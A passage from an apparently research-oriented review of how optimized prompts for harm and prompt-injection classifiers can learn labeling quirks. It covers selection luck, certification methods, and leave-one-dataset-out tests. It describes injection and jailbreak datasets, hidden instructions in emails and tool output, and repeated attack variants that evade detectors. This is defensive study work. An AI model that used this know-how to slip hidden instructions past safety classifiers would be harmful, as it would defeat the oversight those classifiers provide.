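| Average | 58.5 | 71.5 | 56.1 | 63.5 |

Tuning raised agreement on confessions by 29 points for Coder A and hardly at all for Coder B. If the search had only made the codebook clearer, agreement should have risen for both. Other optimizers also produce this effect. GEPA and MIPROv2 did slightly better on Coder A's labels, averaging about 74%.

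A more direct test swapped the prompts. On 35 messages that both coders had labeled for intimacy, the prompt tuned to Coder A matched Coder A 75.2% of the time but Coder B only 41.0%. The prompt tuned to Coder B matched Coder B 71.4% of the time and Coder A 51.4%. On a different set of messages, the original prompt had matched Coder B 54.9% of the time, so tuning to Coder A probably made the prompt worse for Coder B. The test is small, but the gaps between the two tuned prompts are large, about eight messages on Coder A's labels and eleven on Coder B's.

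These gains don't show whether the prompts learned where each coder draws the line between labels or merely which labels each coder uses most. For Coder A's intimacy labels, accuracy rose by an average of 23 points over three splits of the data, while macro-F1, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, rose by 12 points on one split. Part of the gain may therefore come from choosing Coder A's usual labels more often. That can't explain all the gains, because macro-F1 rose by more than accuracy on Coder B's labels for level of disclosure.

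Stronger models still needed prompt tuning, because a model can't infer one person's labeling habits from general ability alone. Before tuning, gpt-5.5 matched 45% of Coder A's intimacy labels, less than the smaller gpt-5.4-mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 38%. After tuning, all three matched between 73% and 78%.

Yuan and colleagues built two safeguards into their system. The model that writes the rules must generalize instead of copying examples, and software checks that no validation or test message appears word for word in the final prompt. These safeguards help prevent memorization, but a general rule can still reflect only one coder's habits. For instance, if a coder labels any mention of family as highly intimate, the rule "treat mentions of family as highly intimate" would pass both safeguards.

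### Matching one person's taste

In personal content filtering, the only goal is to match one person's judgment. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (*Promptimizer*, 2025) asked 16 social media users to build filters for YouTube comments. Participants could choose to filter political hate speech, which the researchers kept deliberately vague by describing it as comments that "spread hate or hostility toward people because of who they are". Each participant then labeled 200 comments by their own reading of the description. Twenty were for creating the filter and 100 for testing it.

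Each participant's filter went through three more rounds of changes with each of two methods: automatically, with an adapted version of ProTeGi, and with the participant's help, using Promptimizer. In Promptimizer, participants could pick a mistake and explain it, review groups of similar mistakes, or edit the description. All 16 preferred Promptimizer, although they found it mentally demanding. Performance was about the same, with accuracy of 64% for Promptimizer and 63% for ProTeGi. The published scores call for some caution because the F1 values are higher than is possible given the reported precision and recall.

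Even here, a person's labels did not always match their judgment. While refining the filter, one participant realized they had been wrong to label a comment as one to catch, and changed the label. Participants said the automatic search sometimes reinforced labels they no longer agreed with. For one participant, it mostly added labeled comments to the prompt as examples, which would keep any outdated labels in use.

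Wang and colleagues also had ten YouTube creators use their system for three weeks. The creators made 41 filters, 23 for moderation and 18 for finding comments they wanted to read. Some filters deliberately relied on surface features, such as mentions of Puerto Rico or sarcasm. A rule that catches any comment containing the words "Puerto Rico" would fairly describe what one creator wanted, but in a harm classifier, a rule about a place name would almost certainly reflect a labeling quirk.

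### Whether a learned convention is a success

These experiments use different standards of success. Yuan and colleagues present the differences between the tuned prompts as evidence that their system can capture each coder's interpretation. Pryzant and colleagues similarly describe their optimizer as a way to turn vague task descriptions into "more precise annotation instructions". By this standard, a prompt that reproduces an annotator's conventions succeeds. Biddulph and Carroll instead use two scores, one that the search maximizes and one that they actually want to raise. They count a prompt as a failure if it raises the first by lowering the second.

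Both standards make sense, but for different uses. A creator who never wants to read sarcasm is the best authority on that preference. An annotator paid to label attacks for a chatbot company is supposed to apply the company's written policy, which exists partly to protect people who will never see the labels. If that annotator marks every role-play message as an attack, a classifier that learns the habit will block the novelist from the opening example, which neither the novelist nor the company wants.

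Supporters of the first standard can object that nobody observes harm directly. Every harm dataset records someone's judgment, so "the target is harm" might only mean that the target is somebody else's labels. The objection is serious in borderline cases, where two careful people could disagree. For example, they might disagree about whether a chatbot should list grooming techniques for a school project, and a prompt tuned to either one's judgment would not be clearly wrong.

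The objection is much weaker for patterns nobody chose. No annotator decided that questions starting with "Share" are dangerous, and probably none decided that questions under ten words are safe. These patterns come from the way people gathered the texts, so learning them doesn't help a prompt match an annotator's judgment on texts from other sources.

Developers could separate many of these cases by showing the learned rule to the people who made the labels. If the annotators reject "flag role play", the rule fails by their own standard. Their approval would not show that the rule is sound, though. Some of the annotators who called harmless tweets in African American English offensive might approve a rule that did the same, and the people who write such tweets would have good reason to object. A harm classifier is therefore better judged against the policy and the harm that policy is meant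 to prevent, with annotators' labels as evidence about both.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly tests the central claim. No published experiment appears to tune a prompt on harm labels with a known or planted quirk, then remove the quirk and measure the prompt again. Biddulph and Carroll planted cues, but not in harm tasks. Yuan and colleagues used real human labels, but for self-disclosure, and neither coder's labels were a standard for correcting the other's.

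A simple experiment could test whether optimized prompts learn a labeling quirk. A researcher could take carefully labeled requests and put a role-play template around 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, then build a comparison dataset from the same requests with the template around half of each class. The researcher would run the same optimizer on both datasets and test the resulting prompts on new requests, again with the template around half of each class. If prompts from the first dataset missed more plainly worded harmful requests and blocked more harmless role play than prompts from the second, the quirk would be the likely cause.

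Repeating this with weaker links between template and label would show how strong a quirk has to be before a search adopts it. The template example suggests that the answer depends on how well the model already judges harm, so the experiment would need several models. Each search would also need many repetitions to average out luck.

### Rules in published prompts

Without that experiment, the published prompts offer some weaker evidence. Their rules fall roughly into three kinds. Some describe harm, such as threats or dehumanizing language. Others set policy, such as whether sarcasm counts. The rest rely on surface features, such as topic, wording or length, that can stay the same when the harm changes.

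Most available examples concern hate speech in Ethos, the collection of online comments that Pryzant and colleagues used. *Efficient and Accurate Prompt Optimization* (2024) includes a full prompt that ProTeGi found on this dataset, and *GAAPO* (2025) compares prompts from several optimizers on a version with more detailed labels. The table sorts some of the rules in these prompts, along with rules from two searches described earlier.

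| Rule | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Look for text that promotes violence or discrimination | *Efficient and Accurate Prompt Optimization* | Harm |
| Look for text that belittles or dehumanizes people because of race, religion, disability and similar traits | *Efficient and Accurate Prompt Optimization* | Harm, with a policy choice about which traits count |
| Include coded, sarcastic and ironic language | *Efficient and Accurate Prompt Optimization* | Policy |
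| Follow "hate speech policies", with no particular policy named | *GAAPO* | Policy |
| Treat racial slurs and derogatory gender terms as examples of hate speech | *GAAPO* | Surface wording, though often a sign of harm |
| Decide whether a message is related to child grooming | Pryzant and colleagues | Surface topic |
| Treat role play as unsafe if it comes with harmful content and an attempt to override the model's rules | Ye and colleagues | Harm, combined with a surface feature |
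| Treat questions under ten words as safe if they have no harm keywords | Ye and colleagues | Surface length and wording |

The written rules in the Ethos prompts are mostly ordinary definitions of hate speech. This fits the earlier finding that language models tend to rely on what they already know about a task. The clearest surface rules come from other datasets, and the rule about grooming was only a candidate.

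A prompt's examples can be narrower than its rules. The full ProTeGi prompt includes four example comments, two about gender and two about disability. All four name the group they insult and are labeled as hate speech. Without harmless comments for contrast, a model that relied on these examples might flag any comment that names such a group, including "My deaf neighbor taught me to bake bread." The prompt's written definition should prevent some of these errors.

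Handwritten prompts can also contain surface rules. Lemos and colleagues compared their tuned jailbreak detector with a handwritten prompt that told the model to classify requests on "sensitive topics" as jailbreaks. The handwritten prompt had perfect recall but only 72% precision, so 28% of the requests it flagged were not jailbreaks. A topic rule in an optimized prompt may therefore have come from the seed prompt rather than from the optimizer learning a quirk.

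The content filter that blocked some of Lemos and colleagues' test prompts also kept the researchers from tuning the instructions. Others who run searches on harmful text may have the same problem, which could be one reason so few optimized instructions for detecting attacks have been published.

The few prompts that researchers chose to print can't show how common surface rules are. A rule's wording also doesn't reveal why the search kept it. For example, at least one sarcastic comment about Muslims in Ethos is labeled as not hate speech, even though the instruction to include sarcasm sounds like a considered policy. The instruction may have improved the verdicts on other comments, or it may have had no effect and the search kept it because it was in the same prompt as a better rule.

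## Why a random test split can miss the problem

Developers usually test an optimized prompt on examples that the search never used. Most often these come from a random split, which divides one dataset by chance into training, validation and test sets. Abraham, Arnal and Marie (2025) did roughly this in *Prompt Selection Matters* for seven annotation tasks, including hate speech detection in tweets. For each task, their software tried about 90 wordings on 400 labeled examples, and they then scored the best one on the rest of the dataset "to guarantee an unbiased estimate of the prompt's accuracy".

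A random test split gives an unbiased estimate of a prompt's performance on texts from the same dataset. How well that estimate holds for other texts depends on why the prompt won the search. It may have won by luck, because it happened to do well on the examples used to choose it. New examples from the same dataset expose this, because the luck doesn't carry over. A prompt can also win by exploiting a labeling quirk. A random split spreads the quirk evenly over all parts of the dataset, so the prompt benefits from it again on the test examples.

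The two problems add up:

V − U = (V − D) + (D − U)

V is the winning prompt's validation score, D is its accuracy on an unlimited supply of new examples from the same source, and U is its accuracy in actual use. Selection luck makes V higher than D, and a quirk makes D higher than U. A random test split estimates D, so it can reveal the luck but not the quirk. If the template rule from the earlier example had a lucky validation score of 93%, a random test split would show about 90%. The developer would discover the 3 points of luck but miss the 40 points lost when the template stops predicting the label.

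### How luck picks a winner

Suppose an optimizer compares 50 prompts, each of which is right 85% of the time in the long run. On 100 validation examples, each score has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. If the prompts make their errors independently, the best score will most likely be 92% or 93%, even though the prompts are equally accurate. On new examples, the winning prompt's expected score would be 85%.

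Real prompts make correlated errors because most candidates are rewordings of one another, the same model runs them all, and the optimizer scores them on the same examples. Nearly all of them will catch a plain request for bomb instructions, and nearly all may miss the same well-hidden attack. Suppose that all 50 prompts get the same 70 examples right and the same 10 wrong, and that each prompt has a 75% chance of getting each of the other 20 right. Every prompt still averages 85%, but the best score averages about 89%, because the prompts' scores can differ only on those 20 examples.

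*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) studies image classifiers that researchers had compared many times on the same test set. In theory, if someone chooses k models without looking at the n test examples, the error in their scores can be on the order of √(log k / n). If the choice of models depends on earlier results, the bias can be as large as √(k / n). For 50 models and 100 examples, these are about 0.2 and 0.7, and a bias of 0.7 would make the scores nearly worthless. In practice the bias is much smaller, which the paper attributes to the models making similar mistakes.

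Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out the effect for prompts. They consider a search that scores several candidates against the current prompt and picks the one with the largest measured gain. Part of the noise in these gains is common to all candidates, because they face the same examples and the same current prompt. The common part can't change which candidate wins. If the scoring examples are new and the noise follows a normal distribution, the winner's gain is too high by an average of

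κe² / √(s² + e²)

Here e is the standard deviation of each candidate's own noise, s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies, and κ grows with the number of candidates, from 1.03 for 4 to about 2.25 for 50. In the example with independent errors, s is zero and e is 3.6 points, so the formula gives about eight points. If the true accuracies also varied by 3.6 points, it would give less than six, because part of the winner's lead would come from higher true accuracy.

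In Hu and Tang's experiments, noise specific to each candidate prompt made up 44% to 60% of the total variance. Among equally good prompts, luck would then raise the winner's score about two thirds to three quarters as much as it would if the prompts shared no noise.

### Reusing the validation examples

An optimizer often scores the candidates from every round on the same validation examples, which statisticians call adaptive reuse. A prompt that scores well by luck keeps that score, so the search may build on wording that just happened to suit those examples.

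Hu and Tang measured this by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for text classification and math problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the software adopted the best one if it beat the current prompt on a fixed set of selection examples. Hu and Tang also scored the prompts on 600 other examples. The table shows how much the selection examples overstated the gain over the starting prompt, in percentage points.

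| Selection examples | Rewrites adopted in round 1 | Current prompt after 11 to 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

The overstatement grew with reuse, but much more slowly than if every round had added as much as the first. One likely reason is that later rewrites have to beat a lucky score on the same examples, and may not be as lucky themselves. This limits further overstatement but may also keep out better prompts. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, but their experiments don't isolate it from other causes.

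They found the same problem in standard optimizers. With 16 validation examples, the gain in validation score exceeded the gain on other examples by as much as 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2. When they scored the starting and current prompts on 64 examples the search had never used for selection, the bias disappeared on average, although a single estimate was still off by about six points. A random test split provides such examples, so it is a good remedy for selection luck if it is large enough.

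### Gaps in published searches

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, report one of the clearest cases of prompt search raising validation grades more than test grades. They used GEPA to improve the prompts of an AI agent that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. Language models graded the reports from 0 to 1. They gave GEPA 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks, and kept 500 more for testing. In the main search, which they repeated twice, the average validation grade rose from 0.672 to 0.874, while the test grade rose only from 0.702 to 0.781.

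| Search | Gain on 24 validation tasks | Gain on 500 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| First repeat | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| Second repeat | 0.147 | 0.112 |

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection from a small sample with noisy grading, rather than to memorization. Nearly half of the winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, but even on those 24 questions the prompt gained only 0.090, about the same as on the test tasks. The size of the gap is consistent with their explanation. Given how much the gain varied between test tasks, its standard error on 24 tasks is about 0.065, so the main search's gap is just under two standard errors, before allowing for GEPA having picked the best of seven prompts.

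The test was stricter than a random split because the three parts shared no topics. Still, the same models graded every part, so any habit of theirs could have raised both the validation and test grades, and adding test tasks graded by those models could not have shown whether it had. To check, Lumer and colleagues had a model from another company regrade 12 test tasks. The gain was 0.129 with the new grader and 0.069 with the original graders, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the original graders' habits.

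Feedback from test examples can inflate scores far more than selection does. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports a side experiment in optimizing a prompt for deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay in a US court. The starting prompt got 44 of 64 test examples right. When the optimizer didn't see the test examples, its final prompt got 47 right, or 73.4%. When it received them as feedback, its final prompt got 61 right, or 95.3%, because it could write rules for the same examples used to score the prompt.

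In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud kept the test examples out of the search. Over 17 searches that returned a new prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples. The validation examples also served as feedback, so the gap between the two gains reflects both luck and rules fitted to those examples. One search on the hearsay task raised validation accuracy from 19 to 24 of 25 examples (76% to 96%). On the 49 test examples, the new prompt corrected seven errors and introduced six, for a net gain of one.

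Some prompt searches show almost no gap between the examples they used and held-out ones. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) used three prompts to extract the same information from hospital discharge notes. Software revised one prompt to reduce its disagreements with the other two on 150 notes. The prompts' median agreement was 0.70 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect) both on those notes and on another 150 that the revision hadn't used.

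Luck had little opportunity to affect the result, because the software made only two rounds of revisions and accepted a rewrite if it kept the required format, instead of choosing the highest of many scores. The result also concerns agreement between prompts, not accuracy. If all three prompts had misread a phrase in the same way, they would have agreed on both sets of notes, and Murin had no human labels for detecting the error.

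*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for harm labels. It compared 36 prompts with a seed prompt on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled as toxic or not. Optimizers produced 25 of the prompts, and the other 11 were one-line edits that made the seed prompt more or less strict. The comments mention eight identity groups. Each prompt's score was its accuracy on the group where it did worst, with toxic and harmless comments weighted equally.

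The best prompt beat the seed by 1.9 points. To estimate how large a gain chance alone could produce, Marchenko and Somov repeatedly resampled the test comments, adjusted the results so that no prompt was better than the seed on average, and recorded the largest gain each time. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, more than the best prompt's actual gain. No prompt significantly improved balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments, over the whole test set.

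No optimizer had used these test comments, but choosing the best of 36 prompts by their scores on them again favored prompts that scored well by luck. A test set gives an unbiased score only for a prompt chosen before anyone looked at the test results. But when Marchenko and Somov made the same comparison on MultiNLI, the language inference dataset, the best prompt gained more than chance could plausibly explain.

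### Guarantees instead of estimates

A developer may want an upper limit on a prompt's error rate rather than an estimate. Generalization bounds provide such limits, but for prompts they are still very loose. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) computed limits for hate speech prompts on the Ethos dataset from each prompt's training errors, the number of examples, and the probability a language model assigned to the prompt's wording. The tightest limit was 47%, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a measured test error of 11%. A longer prompt tuned for accuracy had a test error of 14%, but its limit was above 100% and therefore useless.

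Jawad and colleagues get much tighter limits by setting aside labeled examples just for this purpose. The developer chooses a maximum missed-attack rate, and the software looks for the prompt that passes the most harmless messages without exceeding it. Their simpler method, called CPS for Certified Prompt Search, works as follows:

1. It divides the dataset at random into 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for testing.
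2. It draws 20 random samples from the training part and runs GEPA on each, which produces 20 prompts.
3. It runs all 20 prompts on the certification attacks and computes an upper limit on each prompt's missed-attack rate.
4. It keeps the prompts whose limit is no higher than the developer's maximum and picks the one that passes the most harmless certification messages.

The test part then provides a final check. If no prompt meets the requirement, CPS returns nothing.

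The upper limit in step 3 is the Clopper-Pearson bound. For a prompt that misses k of m attacks, it is the missed-attack rate r that solves

P(X ≤ k) = β

where X is the number of misses among m attacks at a true rate of r, and β is the accepted probability that the limit is too low. If the true rate were any higher than r, a count as low as k would be even less likely than β.

Jawad and colleagues accept a total failure probability of 10%. CPS divides this equally among the 20 prompts, so β is 0.005 for each. The chance that any of the 20 limits is too low is then at most 10%, however similar the prompts' errors are. This accounts for selection luck because the guarantee covers all 20 limits, including the winning prompt's.

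The certification part of Deepset, the public collection of direct attacks, has 149 attacks. Suppose the developer accepts a miss rate of at most 10%. A prompt that truly misses 10% of attacks would miss about 15 of these on average. The probability that it misses five or fewer is 0.21%, and the probability that it misses six or fewer is 0.60%. Only the first is below the 0.5% limit, so a prompt can miss at most five attacks, or 3.4%, and still qualify. A single prompt fixed in advance could have missed nine, so searching among 20 prompts makes it noticeably harder to qualify on a small dataset.

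The share of attacks a prompt could miss falls as the dataset grows. BIPIA, a set of outside documents, some of which contain hidden instructions, has 903 attacks in its certification part. By the same calculation, a prompt could miss up to 67 of them, or 7.4%.

### Certification during the search

CPS can't improve a prompt after certification. If all 20 prompts miss six Deepset attacks, the developer can't revise them based on those misses and test again on the same data. The revised prompts would depend on the certification data, and dividing the failure probability by the number of prompts is valid only if the prompts don't depend on it.

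The second method, CRISP, allows revisions but strictly limits what the search learns from the certification attacks. It runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, a language model can make two revisions: it rewrites the best certified prompt to pass more harmless messages, and the most promising uncertified prompt to miss fewer attacks. It sees example mistakes only from the training part. A procedure called Guess-and-Check, a form of reusable holdout, then evaluates each new prompt:

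1. It computes an upper limit from the training attacks. If this exceeds the developer's maximum, it rejects the prompt without using the certification attacks.
2. Otherwise, it computes a second limit from the certification attacks. If the training limit is higher, it reports the training limit, so the search learns only that the prompt passed the check.
3. If the training limit isn't higher, it reports a coarsely rounded estimate from the certification attacks plus a safety margin. This reveals more, so it uses up part of a fixed budget.

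The search stops when the budget runs out. CRISP uses the harmless certification messages only at the end, to pick the certified prompt that passes the most of them.

The guarantee still holds after the revisions because the search can receive only a limited number of different reports. With the training data and the model's random choices fixed, one could list in advance every prompt that CRISP might write after every possible sequence of reports, and coarse rounding keeps that list short. The certification attacks only determine which sequence occurs. CRISP spreads the 10% failure probability over the whole list, so the limits hold for any of these sequences.

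Each further check gets a smaller share of the failure probability, which makes it harder to pass. Deepset's training part has only 58 attacks, so with a 10% maximum, the published formula allows at most four checks there. By the fifth, even a prompt that missed none of the 58 would have a training limit above 10%.

### How the certified prompts did

Jawad and colleagues compared both methods with three optimizers that maximize average accuracy. All started from the same short seed prompt. The classifier was gpt-5.4-mini. The table gives the missed-attack rate on the test part, then the benign pass rate, both in percent. A dash means CPS certified no prompt.

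| Prompt | BIPIA: missed | BIPIA: passed | Deepset: missed | Deepset: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 38 | 93 | 35 | 97 |
| GEPA | 40 | 95 | 15 | 100 |
| ProTeGi | 15 | 78 | 11 | 99 |
| MIPROv2 | 21 | 88 | 24 | 99 |
| CPS, 10% maximum | – | – | – | – |
| CRISP, 10% maximum | 1 | 78 | 4 | 94 |
| CPS, 20% maximum | – | – | 9 | 99 |
| CRISP, 20% maximum | 14 | 85 | 5 | 99 |
| CPS, 30% maximum | 17 | 86 | 15 | 100 |
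| CRISP, 30% maximum | 18 | 89 | 9 | 100 |

On BIPIA, GEPA's prompt missed 40% of attacks, compared with 38% for the seed prompt it was meant to improve. It also passed slightly more harmless documents, so overall accuracy stayed at about 78%. Any advantage it had on GEPA's validation examples was therefore probably luck. With the older gpt-4o-mini as the classifier, however, GEPA reduced the missed-attack rate from 60% to 33%.

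Every certified prompt stayed below its maximum on the test part. Jawad and colleagues then ran CRISP with gpt-4o-mini on 50 random splits of BIPIA. With a 20% maximum, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of the 50 runs, and all 49 stayed below 20% on their test parts. With a 30% maximum, it certified a prompt in all 50 runs, and all 50 stayed below 30%. The guarantee required only 90% of prompts to stay below the maximum, so the method is cautious.

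The guarantee is much weaker for harmless messages. CPS picks the certified prompt with the highest measured benign pass rate, but another certified prompt may have a higher true rate. On Deepset, again with a 10% failure probability, the formula ensures only that the chosen prompt's true rate is within about 22 points of the best certified prompt's.

The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying. Jawad and colleagues took 30 BIPIA attacks and allowed up to 100 altered versions of each, counting an attack as missed if any version got through. GEPA's prompt missed 80% of the attacks by the hundredth attempt, while CRISP's prompt with a 10% maximum missed no more than 7%. But that CRISP prompt also blocked 42% of the harmless documents in the main test.

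### A valid certificate for a bad rule

The 50 repeated splits confirm the statistics, but they all came from the same collection of BIPIA documents. If a hidden feature of that collection predicts the label, it does so in the training, certification and test parts of every split. Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the attacks, the users or the model behind the classifier can invalidate the certificate.

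CPS could prefer a prompt because of a quirk. Suppose it chose between the template rule and the harm-judging prompt from the earlier example, with a maximum miss rate of 20% and 900 certification attacks. The template rule would miss about 90 attacks, so the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 13%, compared with about 15% for the harm-judging prompt. Both would qualify, and CPS would normally pick the template rule because it passes 90% of the harmless messages instead of 88%. The certificate would be valid for messages from that dataset, but the rule would miss half of the attacks once the template became equally common in both classes. More certification data would make the certificate look better, because the limit would move closer to 10%, the rule's true miss rate in that dataset.

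Something similar could happen with Jawad and colleagues' own dataset on sensitive information. It has no examples of harmful advice without private data, so CPS could certify a prompt that blocked every harmful reply. The certified prompts let through 96% to 97% of the harmless test replies, but that doesn't show whether they detect private data or harm in general.

The number of certification attacks can also make them seem more varied than they are. If software had produced Deepset's 149 attacks from 15 templates, a prompt that recognized those templates might catch all 149. The certificate would then hold for further attacks made from the same templates in the same proportions, but it wouldn't cover attacks from other templates. Removing exact duplicates, as Jawad and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this, because messages from the same template can still differ in the details it leaves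 open.

A developer could reduce this problem by keeping all messages from one template in the same part of the split, as Lumer and colleagues did with topics. That requires knowing which messages belong together, and it doesn't help with a labeling habit that affects the whole dataset, such as an annotator's tendency to mark all role play as an attack. Detecting such a habit requires test labels from another source, which is the reason to test on datasets that weren't used in the search.

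## Tests on unseen datasets and new red-team prompts

A held-out dataset comes from a different source than the data a developer used to write, tune or select a prompt, so a prompt that relies on quirks of the tuning data will probably be less accurate on it. But a new source usually also has new topics, new kinds of attacks and a different labeling policy, and any of these can lower a prompt's score even if it doesn't rely on labeling quirks.

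A mild version of the test uses the same dataset but withholds some attack types from training. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a trained detector labeled every text correctly on a random split, but only 75.5% correctly when three attack types were missing from its training data. The prompts came from shared templates, and 70% of the random split's test texts began with the same 50 characters as a training text.

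Withholding attacks from training, but not harmless prompts, can make the test too easy. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for messages that try to extract a chatbot's confidential instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of training in turn, the detector still caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average, with no false alarms. Because the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same pool, the detector may have learned what the attacks have in common, but it could also have achieved this result by recognizing that pool and flagging everything else.

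### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing, or LODO, withholds a whole dataset, including its harmless texts. With K datasets, the score for dataset Dᵢ is

LODOᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and the metric is accuracy or some other score. The tester repeats this K times, leaving out each dataset once.

For an optimized prompt, "training" means rerunning the whole prompt search, so LODO with 13 datasets takes 13 searches and produces 13 different prompts. LODO therefore evaluates the developer's search method. The developer will probably tune the final deployed prompt on all 13 datasets, and LODO doesn't test that prompt on an unseen dataset.

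*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied LODO to trained classifiers of malicious prompts. Fomin pooled about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets, then combined two very similar datasets, which left 17. The attacks include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails or in the output of software tools. The harmless texts include office emails and ordinary requests to chatbots. Each classifier computed a weighted sum of a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads a text.

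The main measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Fomin split the merged data at random into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. With Llama 3.1 8B as the language model, this cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, while leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing gave 0.912. The classifier therefore ranked a harmless text above a malicious one in about 9% of pairs under LODO, compared with 0.4% in cross-validation. Across four language models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165, with the largest drop for the smallest model.

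Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new texts from a familiar source with accuracy on texts from an unfamiliar one. The table gives percentages.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source left out | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
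| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different texts from each source, so the drops are approximate. Deepset's test set has only 116 texts, so chance alone could produce a drop of 2.5 points.

Results for one dataset can also depend heavily on the language model. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool output, the classifier built on Llama caught 98.9% of these attacks and the one built on the smallest Qwen model caught none. Both had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation.

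### How much of the gap comes from recognizing sources

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks, and five contain only harmless texts. By Fomin's counts, guessing a text's label from its source dataset alone would be correct about 90% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "harmless".

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each text came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. A harm classifier could use the same information, but this result doesn't show that it does.

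Fomin looked for more direct evidence in a version of the harm classifier built on more interpretable features, such as one that responds to toxic role play. If a feature's weight shrinks by more than half when a particular dataset is left out, much of the feature's value probably comes from that dataset. By this test, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts. Other reasonable cutoffs give counts from 7 to 28.

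Removing all 14 features lowered average AUC on the unseen datasets with both classes only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information and compensate for the loss, and explicitly does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Alternatively, the 14 features may never have mattered much.

Another experiment suggests that information about the source is hard to separate from information about attacks. Fomin removed the 16 patterns of activation that best distinguished the datasets. Accuracy under LODO fell by 1.75 points, while removing random patterns made almost no difference. Accuracy rose by 21 points on LLMail, a set of attacks hidden in emails, and fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. This makes sense if some signs of a source are also signs of an attack. For example, text from a software tool is typical of InjecAgent, and it is also where an attacker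 might hide an instruction to hijack an AI agent.

The datasets with only one class can't account for the whole gap. On five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless texts, the gap between cross-validation and LODO averaged 12.5 points. That average excludes BIPIA, which is 95% attacks and had a much larger gap.

Leaving out a dataset can also create a misleading cue. Enron consists of 10,000 harmless office emails. Without it, most of the emails left in the training data probably come from LLMail, which contains only attacks, and from BIPIA. A classifier could then learn to treat emails as dangerous and flag even a note about rescheduling a meeting. Some of the drop on Enron may therefore come from a cue that was much weaker when Enron was in the training data.

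LODO can also withhold most of what a classifier could learn about one kind of harm. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests made without any trick. When Fomin left out one of them at a time, accuracy on the two was 71.1%. Leaving out both lowered it to 44.6%. The classifier had lost its main evidence that such requests count as malicious, so much of this drop comes from not knowing the policy.

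LODO can also make a classifier look better than it is. Fomin found that 10.5% of the texts, all harmless prompts, had exact copies in another dataset, so some of the "unseen" texts were in the training data. If two datasets come from similar methods, leaving out one still lets the classifier learn their shared quirks from the other.

The cutoff for flagging a text is another source of error. For Fomin's classifier, the best cutoff ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. *Confidently Wrong* describes another evaluation, Gate AI, that sets a single cutoff that produces few false alarms and uses LODO to test whether that cutoff still works on other datasets. A prompted classifier that answers in one word has no cutoff to adjust, so the wording of its prompt largely determines how strict it is.

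### Four prompts for the same judge

Fomin shows how much a prompt's wording can matter. Llama 3.1 8B classified 10,054 texts from six datasets, three of harmless texts and three of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI system reads. Fomin wrote the prompts without an optimizer.

| Prompt | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe" | 11.0% | 1.4% |
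| Names indirect injection as a threat | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Gives the model the role of a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The analyst prompt caught more than eight times as many injections as the basic one. Its false alarm rate averaged 18.9% but varied widely between sources. It flagged 40.6% of the ordinary requests in a dataset called OpenOrca and 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. If it caught BIPIA's attacks at about its average detection rate, it hardly distinguished them from harmless emails.

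An optimizer could easily choose the analyst prompt. At the average rates in the table, on a dataset that is 95% attacks, the analyst prompt would be about 92% accurate and the prompt with three examples about 49%. At the same rates, on a dataset that is 1% attacks, the analyst prompt would be about 81% accurate and the prompt with examples about 96%.

Since no search had tuned these prompts to any labels, a prompt can behave very differently on two datasets without having learned a quirk from either. If an optimized prompt blocks 91% of the emails in an unseen dataset, the developer should check whether the seed prompt blocks them too.

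### Optimized prompts on other datasets

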